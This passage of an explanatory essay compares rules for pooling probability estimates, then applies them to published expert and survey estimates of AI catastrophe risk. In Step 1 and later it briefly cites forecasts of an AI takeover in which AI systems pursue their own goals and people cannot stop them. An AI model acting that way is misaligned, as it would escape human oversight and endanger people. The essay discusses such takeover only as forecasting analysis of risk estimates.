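That solves the problem for the die, but dividing the possibilities more finely is not always better. In another example, two people draw a coin that is either fair or biased two to one toward heads. Both have a credence of 0.6 that it will land heads. Applying upco to heads and tails gives 0.69, which is higher than the 2/3 chance of heads with the biased coin. Dividing the possibilities by both coin type and toss result is worse, at about 0.71. They should instead pool their credences about which coin they have. Both must be 60 percent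 confident that it is biased, so upco takes that to 0.69, and their credence in heads rises to about 0.62. (The paper gives 0.63, apparently an arithmetic slip.)

Easwaran and colleagues suggest pooling opinions on the question that your peer's opinion is sensitive to. They imagine hiking with the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who could not tell a beech from an elm. If you disagree about a distant tree, you should pool your opinions about whether it is deciduous or a conifer, and rely on your own opinion about which deciduous tree or conifer it is.

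Upco also violates Irrelevant Alternatives, but this can be reasonable, as a three-horse race shows. If you and your peer each give every horse 1/3, neither of you should change your credences. Now suppose you both still give Horse A 1/3, but separate evidence has led each of you to give Horse B nearly 2/3 and Horse C almost nothing. Your agreement should make you more confident in B, and the added probability has to come mostly from A, which Upco lowers to about 0.2.

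#### Counting shared evidence twice

If Wilson's peers apply upco to the two hypotheses about the coin before the toss, they get odds of 1 to 1, and seeing the head then raises the odds to 2 to 1, a probability of 0.667. If they both see the head before applying upco, their individual odds are 8 to 1 and 1 to 2, which multiply to 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8. The second result is higher because the head doubled each person's odds before they were multiplied, so it was counted twice.

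So upco does not always commute with conditionalization. Easwaran and colleagues prove that it does when the possibilities you pool over settle whether the evidence is true, as Acme's four outcomes settle whether anvils fail. Wilson's peers could meet this condition by pooling over the type of coin and the result of the toss together. But they would then get 0.8 whether they pooled or conditionalized first, because upco would count twice their shared assumption about how often a fair coin lands heads.

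You can correct for shared evidence if you know what people would have believed on that evidence alone. Suppose three friends in Southern California each give a sunny Saturday a probability of 0.8, because 80 percent of days there are sunny. Plain upco multiplies their odds of 4 to 1 to get 64 to 1, a probability of 0.985, although they have told each other nothing new. The corrected rule divides by the shared odds once for each person after the first. Dividing 64 by 4 twice gives 4, so they stay at 0.8. If two of the friends each found separate evidence that raised their credence to 0.9, the corrected odds would be 9 × 9 / 4, or about 20 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.95.

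People can also create this problem by sharing their opinions with each other. Suppose your credence is 0.8 and two colleagues with separate evidence each have a credence of 0.6. Upco would raise yours to 0.9. But if the colleagues talk to each other first, they both move to 0.69, and counting both new opinions raises yours to 0.95. Giving each colleague half weight returns you to 0.9. Easwaran et al. have no general formula for choosing such weights when people's opinions overlap only partly.

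### Consulting several people in turn

The result of averaging can depend on the order in which you meet your peers. If you start with a credence of 0.3 and average with a peer at 0.5 and then one at 0.8, you end at 0.6. If you meet them in the opposite order, you end at 0.525. Upco gives 0.63 in either order.

Pettigrew and Weisberg's *Jeffrey Pooling* extends this to opinions about different claims. Suppose you are 40 percent confident that candidate X will win an election, and an equally well-informed columnist is 80 percent confident. Averaging gives 60 percent, and upco gives about 73 percent. Your new opinion about X should also affect related opinions, such as whether candidate Y will win another seat. A standard way to do this is Jeffrey conditionalization, in which you keep your credences in Y winning given that X wins and given that X loses, then average them, weighted by your new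 credences in X winning and losing.

Suppose you start with a credence of 0.3 that both candidates win, 0.1 that only X does, 0.2 that only Y does, and 0.4 that neither does. One columnist gives X an 80 percent chance of winning, and a second gives Y a 60 percent chance. If you use averaging with Jeffrey conditionalization, your credence in Y ends up at 0.59 if you read about X first and 0.63 if you read about Y first. With upco, it is 0.72 in either order, because upco multiplies your credences by fixed factors and then rescales them to sum to 1, and the order of multiplication makes no difference. The factors are 8 for worlds where X wins and 2 for the others after the first column, and 6 for worlds where Y wins and 4 for the others after the second.

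Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that upco is the only rule that meets four conditions and always gives the same result regardless of the order in which opinions are combined. First, if one person's credence is 0.5, raising the other's must raise the result. Second, if both credences are 0.5, the result must be 0.5. Third, the result must change continuously as the credences change. Fourth, swapping the two people must not change the result. Averaging and geometric pooling meet all four conditions, but their results can depend on the order.

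This is a strong argument for upco when people have separate evidence, but upco still double-counts evidence they share. If both columnists relied on the same national poll, upco would count the poll twice in either order.

### Treating the opinion as evidence

All these rules are shortcuts for the full Bayesian method, which is to treat "my peer has credence q" as evidence and conditionalize on it. Suppose you know from experience that your peer gives a credence of 0.9 to 30 percent of true claims and 10 percent of false ones. A report of 0.9 should then triple your odds, whereas upco would multiply them by nine. If you think your peer has merely repeated something you already knew, the report should not change your credence.

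Like Elga's formula, this method commutes by construction. It also avoids the impossibility results, because your new credence depends on what you believe about your peer as well as on the two numbers.

However, conditionalizing requires you to already have a view about how your peer's opinions track the truth. If there are four possibilities and your peer's credences come in multiples of 0.25, there are 35 sets of credences your peer might have, and you need credences over 140 combinations of a possibility and a set. With two peers whose credences come in multiples of 0.1, there are more than 300,000 combinations. You are unlikely to have these credences about a professor you have just met. Easwaran et al. and Pettigrew and Weisberg all accept that you should conditionalize if you can, and offer upco for when you can't.

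Averaging can also be a shortcut for conditionalizing in some cases. Suppose you start at 0.5 and expect your peer to report either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability. If you think the claim is true 35 percent of the time when your peer says 0.2, and 65 percent when they say 0.8, conditionalizing gives you exactly the average of your opinion and your peer's. But this means you think your peer's opinions are too extreme, which is an odd thing to assume about every peer.

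Steele (2012), in *Testimony as evidence*, tries to reconcile the two methods. Steele carefully interprets the weights to defend averaging against Richard Bradley's earlier charge that it conflicts with Bayesian updating. But Steele then proposes a minimal role that the weights in any shortcut should play, and the weights in standard averaging don't play it.

In *Learning from others* (2017), Bradley examined cases where Bayesianism requires you to defer fully or partly to experts, and concluded that averaging is compatible with conditionalization only in trivial circumstances. This appeared to contradict 1995 results by Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera. In *Resolving some contradictions in the theory of linear opinion pools* (2020), Dawid and Mortera traced the conflict partly to a mathematical error that, they say, invalidates Bradley's main result. The case against averaging does not depend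 on that result, since the coin and Acme examples show that fixed weights fail when new evidence arrives.

### How the rules compare

Elkin and Pettigrew hold that no pooling strategy works for every occasion, and that you should choose one to suit your purpose, such as making accurate predictions or guiding a group's decisions. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) also aims to match rules to situations and stakes. Elkin and Pettigrew also discuss keeping a range, so that if one person says 20 percent and another says 40 percent, the group's opinion could be the whole interval between them. This keeps the disagreement visible, but the group still has to decide how to act on a range.

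The choice of rule sometimes hardly matters. Elkin and Pettigrew imagine three epidemiologists who are 20, 60 and 70 percent sure that the world will eradicate polio by 2030. Averaging gives 50 percent, geometric pooling gives 49 percent, and upco gives 47 percent. But if all three were 90 percent sure, averaging and geometric pooling would give 90 percent, while upco would give 99.9 percent. To choose between those results, you would need to know whether the epidemiologists had reached their figures independently.

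| Rule | Commutes with conditionalization | Unanimity | Irrelevant Alternatives | Suits shared evidence | Suits separate evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | No | Yes | Yes | Only until new evidence arrives | No |
| Geometric pooling | Yes | No | No | Yes | Partly, but it understates the evidence |
| Fixed prior | Yes | No | No | Yes, if people accept the prior | Yes, if people can state their evidence |
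| Upco | Only if the possibilities settle whether the evidence is true | No | No | Only with a correction | Yes |
| Conditionalizing on opinions | Yes | Not in general | Not in general | Yes, if you know how opinions track the truth | Yes, on the same condition |

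## Weighing expert estimates of AI risk

Published estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe range from far below 1 percent to above 50 percent. The equal weight view is not enough to interpret them, because it doesn't specify who counts as a peer or how to combine the peers' estimates. This section approaches the problem in five steps. Much of the evidence for the first three comes from surveys and arguments about AI. The last two mostly apply rules that philosophers developed for cases involving coins, elections and factories, and their calculations use invented or simplified figures.

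### Step 1: Check that the estimates concern the same event

In November 2026, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'*. Two months earlier, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, had put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026).

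These two estimates are of different risks. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes Christiano's definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and people can no longer stop them. Christiano thinks many people would probably die, but humanity could survive. Suppose someone sees a 40 percent chance of a takeover within ten years, and a one-in-three chance that a takeover would kill everyone. They would put the chance of extinction from such a takeover at about 13 percent, so they could agree with both warnings.

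You also need to know what each estimate assumes. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano put the risk of a takeover over the next year nearer 10 percent than 1 percent, and significantly above 10 percent if developers move at full speed without precautions. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) gives a figure near 50 percent, but over three years and only if the companies take no proactive steps. Wilkins' *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* (2026) quotes another figure, maybe 20 percent within a year, for a wider set of harms that includes collateral damage. Someone who took only the 10, 20 and 50 percent from the headlines could mistake them for a disagreement among three experts. Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (2026) likewise reports Hubinger's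 estimate as conditional on proper safeguards being missing.

### Step 2: Look for systematic estimates

The estimates that reach the news tend to come from people who are alarmed enough to speak up. Hubinger's estimate came in the same week that a colleague, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic over fears of extinction. The resignation set off the surge of public attention that Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe in *AISN #81*. Surveys that put the same question to many people give a better picture of expert opinion.

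The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. In May and June 2026 it asked them about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the answers with no scenario specified.

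| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No scenario attached | 0.3% | 2% | not given |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute contrasts these figures with Anthropic head Dario Amodei's 25 percent estimate, which it describes as the chance of human extinction within a few decades. Step 1 applies here too, because Axios reported in 2025 that Amodei said things might go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction.

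AI Impacts, a research group, surveys a much larger number of AI researchers. *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025) cites its best-known result, a median of about 5 percent for extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. That question sets no date and assumes that people will eventually build human-level AI, so you cannot compare the answer directly with the panel's 2 percent by 2050. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and describes the 2024 results as still to come.

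The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether discussion brings people's views closer together. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats to humanity in four stages, with rewards for accuracy and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The two groups remained far apart after months of argument. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) gives the median expert estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause as 6 percent, and the median superforecaster estimate as 1 percent. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were about 3 percent among AI experts and 0.4 percent among superforecasters.

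Individual estimates also varied widely, which the medians don't show. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90 percent of estimates of the chance of extinction from AI ranged from less than one in a million to 37 percent.

The institute then brought together 22 people who already disagreed. In its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the "concerned" participants, all experts in relevant fields, gave a 20 percent chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The "skeptical" participants, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12 percent. Together they searched for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds. Neither group moved substantially toward the other, and they expected the answer to one of the best questions they found to narrow the gap by only about 1 percentage point.

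Part of this gap depends on the study's definition, which counted only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. A takeover that left a rich economy and some surviving humans would not qualify. When the institute asked about the death of more than 60 percent of humanity within five years, the concerned group's median was 32 percent and the skeptics' was 1 percent. The ratio between the groups fell from more than 160 to about 30. That is still an enormous disagreement, but the change shows how much the ratio between two experts' estimates can depend on the wording of the question.

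### Step 3: Decide whose estimates count, and how much they overlap

To apply Elga's test for a peer, you need some idea of how reliable each person is on this question. A track record would help, but Gold (2026) objects in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Gold concludes that a figure like Hubinger's misleads people who take it for an expert estimate.

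The lack of a track record is a good reason not to treat expert estimates of AI risk like weather forecasts. It doesn't favor a low number, though, since a skeptic's 0.1 percent has no better record. People who refuse to give any number still have to decide how much precaution is justified.

Forecasters' track records on related questions help somewhat in weighing their estimates of AI risk, but superforecasters earned theirs on short-term questions and have underestimated AI progress. In the 2022 tournament, they gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6 percent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Good forecasters also disagree with one another. Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent.

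AI systems raise the same difficulty. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) reports that they now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, but that researchers do not yet know how far this success extends to other kinds of questions. The Forecasting Research Institute already publishes weekly catastrophe forecasts from a group of AI models.

#### How far to defer

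Gregory Lewis's essay *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) argues that you should usually give almost no weight to which view you find most persuasive, and instead adopt the view of an idealized consensus of experts. You can still form and report your own impression, as long as you keep it separate from the credence you act on. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most confident people predicting extinction from AI, argued against modesty in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), mainly because experts sometimes work under incentives that reward something other than being right, and an outsider can sometimes see this.

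Lewis's position is strongest where a consensus exists. On AI risk, it mostly replaces the question of how large the risk is with the question of whether AI researchers, safety specialists or superforecasters are the relevant experts. Their median estimates differ by a factor of ten or more. Setting aside your own reasoning about the risk doesn't help much either, because the concerned and the skeptical also disagree about related matters, such as how quickly AI will improve and how well institutions will respond, and your opinion of those matters affects whom you trust. Elga describes the same difficulty in his example of Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion.

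Ben Garfinkel tried a more direct test in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). Garfinkel thought that many people concerned about AI gave Yudkowsky's views too much weight, and looked at Yudkowsky's earlier predictions about technology, which included near-term extinction from nanotechnology and a substantial chance that Yudkowsky's own small team would build human-level AI before 2010. Critics replied that the list was selective, and that Yudkowsky was only about 20 when he made the nanotechnology prediction.

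Garfinkel's evidence is a reason to defer less to Yudkowsky, but it does not refute Yudkowsky's arguments, which you can assess separately. It is only fair to apply the same test to people who expected AI to progress slowly.

#### Whether the opinions are independent

Ten experts who have persuaded one another provide less evidence than ten who reached the same view separately. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) describes how Christiano's interview added to a sense that enormous changes might be only months away. If you count Häggström's new view alongside Christiano's, you partly count Christiano's view twice.

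Some experts give estimates that already take other people's opinions into account. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes two figures from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. If advising governments, Hinton would give a 10 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years, but his personal view is that the existential risk is above 50 percent. Hinton has said that 10 to 20 percent is plausible after allowing for what other people think. Pooling that lower figure with other experts' estimates would count their opinions twice, so the personal view is the better one to pool.

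Survey design can reduce the pressure to agree. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a late 2025 study of AI risks by researchers at the University of Queensland and MIT, who used the Delphi method. Over three rounds, experts rated each risk anonymously, read one another's reasoning and revised their answers. Anonymity limits conformity, but answers that people revise after reading the same arguments are no longer independent. The same worry applies to AI forecasters. In the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model does its own research, but models that learned from similar text may well make similar mistakes.

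#### When a layperson can use upco

In *Updating on the evidence of others*, Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024) ask what you should do when two experts differ and you would have adopted either one's credence if you had heard it alone. Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera's 1995 results imply that you can consistently plan to split the difference only if you are certain that the experts will never differ. Zhang has extended the result to any rule that always gives a number strictly between two different credences, at least when the number of possibilities is finite. For a single claim and its denial, this also rules out geometric pooling.

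Upco avoids this problem because its result can fall outside the range of the estimates. Pettigrew and Weisberg show that it gives the right answer under two conditions. You and both experts must have started from the same prior, and the experts' evidence must be independent given that the claim is true and also given that it is false. When both conditions hold, you apply upco and divide out the shared prior, as with the three friends' weather forecasts.

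For example, suppose everyone starts out giving a claim a 10 percent chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9. Separate evidence takes one expert to 25 percent (1 to 3) and another to 40 percent (2 to 3). The first expert's evidence tripled the odds, and the second's multiplied them by six. Together they multiply the odds by 18, which gives 2 to 1, or 67 percent. Someone who combines the evidence should therefore think the claim is probably true, even though both experts think it is probably false.

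If the experts started from other priors, you can divide by those instead, as long as you know them. Pettigrew and Weisberg's examples are about coins and opinion polls. Their conditions are hard to meet for AI risk, because the experts read many of the same papers and test results and hardly anyone knows their priors. The skeptical and concerned forecasters still disagreed widely after long discussion, which suggests that they differ mainly in how they interpret the evidence they share.

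### Step 4: Choose a rule and see how much depends on it

Suppose two experts estimate the probability of the same event at 0.1 percent and 20 percent, which is close to the gap between the skeptical and concerned groups. The first column of figures shows the result of applying each rule to these estimates. The other two columns show the results if one expert gives a different answer.

| Rule | 0.1% and 20% | 0.01% and 20% | 0.1% and 40% |
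|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Geometric pooling | 1.6% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Upco | 0.025% | 0.0025% | 0.067% |

The arithmetic average depends almost entirely on the higher estimate, so it hardly changes if the skeptic's estimate falls tenfold. Geometric pooling responds to ratios, so its result changes a great deal depending on whether the skeptic means one in a thousand or one in ten thousand, a distinction few people can draw reliably. A single estimate of zero would also make the pooled estimate zero, and seven forecasters in the 2022 tournament answered exactly zero.

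Plain upco gives a lower figure than either expert because it treats 50 percent as the starting point, so it counts both estimates as evidence against a catastrophe. If the experts shared a prior of 1 percent, the corrected rule gives 2.4 percent. If they shared a prior of 0.1 percent, it gives 20 percent, because only the concerned expert has found anything that changes the odds. Upco gives very little guidance here unless you can say what the prior was.

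In practice, the choice is therefore usually between the average and the geometric mean of odds, and forecasters disagree about which to use. Defenders of the geometric mean point out that it gives the same result whether experts update on new evidence before or after their estimates are pooled. Their opponents reply that the average is right when experts reason from incompatible assumptions and only one set can be correct. If you give the concerned group's picture of AI and the skeptics' picture a 50 percent chance each of being right, your probability of catastrophe should be the average of their estimates, 10 percent. One defender of the geometric mean conceded this case but still leaned toward the geometric mean for experts who have already considered other people's arguments.

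A card game shows that no rule for combining estimates can work from the numbers alone. A dealer gives three players one card each from a jack, a queen and a king, and the highest card wins. Players A and B look at their own cards, and each privately tells you that C has a 50 percent chance of winning. A player with the king would have said zero, so C must have it, and the right answer is 100 percent. Averaging, geometric pooling and plain upco all give 50 percent. Correcting upco for the prior of 1/3 gives only 67 percent, because the players' cards are not independent evidence.

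Defenders of the geometric mean reply that the game is unusual because B's answer is worth more once you have heard A's, whereas each extra forecast normally adds less than the one before. That seems right for most surveys, but an expert with inside information could be an exception. If a senior official gives an odd new policy a 90 percent chance and everyone else gives it 1 percent, you should probably take the policy more seriously than if everyone had said 10 percent. Some staff at AI companies may have similar inside information, since they see systems before the public does.

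For AI risk, averaging makes sense if you think one camp has basically the right picture but can't tell which, while geometric pooling makes sense if you think both camps are weighing the same considerations but judging them differently. If you can't tell which method fits, you can check whether the choice would change your decision. IDM notes that many risk-governance frameworks treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. If the two estimates in the example covered the next five years, the average would just reach that threshold and the geometric pool would be well below it.

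### Step 5: Keep the stages apart

An estimate of the probability of catastrophe from AI combines at least two judgments: whether developers will build advanced AI by some date, and how dangerous it would be. Suppose expert A gives a probability of 0.9 that advanced AI is built by that date, and 0.5 that it causes a catastrophe if advanced AI is built. Expert B gives 0.3 and 0.05. The three possible outcomes are no advanced AI by that date, advanced AI without a catastrophe, and advanced AI with one.

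| | Catastrophe | Advanced AI, no catastrophe | No advanced AI | Catastrophe, given advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Expert B | 0.015 | 0.285 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Simple average | 0.233 | 0.368 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Geometric pooling | 0.117 | 0.508 | 0.375 | 0.19 |

Now suppose the AI arrives. If you averaged the experts' credences beforehand and then conditionalize on its arrival, your probability of catastrophe becomes 0.39. If you instead wait and average their updated credences, 0.5 and 0.05, you get 0.275. Acme lost money because of this same dependence on order. Geometric pooling over the three outcomes gives 0.19 in either order.

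The figure of 0.39 is higher because A gave the arrival three times the probability that B did. Averaging first therefore gives A three times B's weight afterward. You might endorse that if you think someone who foresaw the AI probably understands its dangers better. But forecasting when engineers will succeed and judging whether their system will be safe are different skills, so you could reasonably object to giving A that much extra weight. If you recorded only each expert's overall chance of catastrophe, 0.45 and 0.015, you couldn't make this choice.

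Combining estimates of annual risk raises a similar problem. Suppose one expert thinks the risk is 0.1 percent every year and another thinks it is 20 percent every year. If you average these and apply the result for ten years, you get a 65 percent chance of catastrophe. If you first calculate each expert's ten-year risk (1 percent and 89 percent) and then average, you get 45 percent. The second method is better if you think one of the two is right, because each safe year is evidence for the lower estimate, and the first method leaves that evidence out.

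Some published estimates already separate the stages. Christiano told Patel there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at almost everything, within a year if developers do not slow down. You can accept Christiano's view of how dangerous such a system would be and still think it is further off. The Forecasting Research Institute's two scenarios separate the stages for a whole panel. Someone who adopted the median expert's 2 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 would have reason to move toward 5 percent if progress up to 2030 was rapid. This update is only approximate, because the median for each question may come from a different expert, and medians need not obey the rules of probability as one person's credences should.
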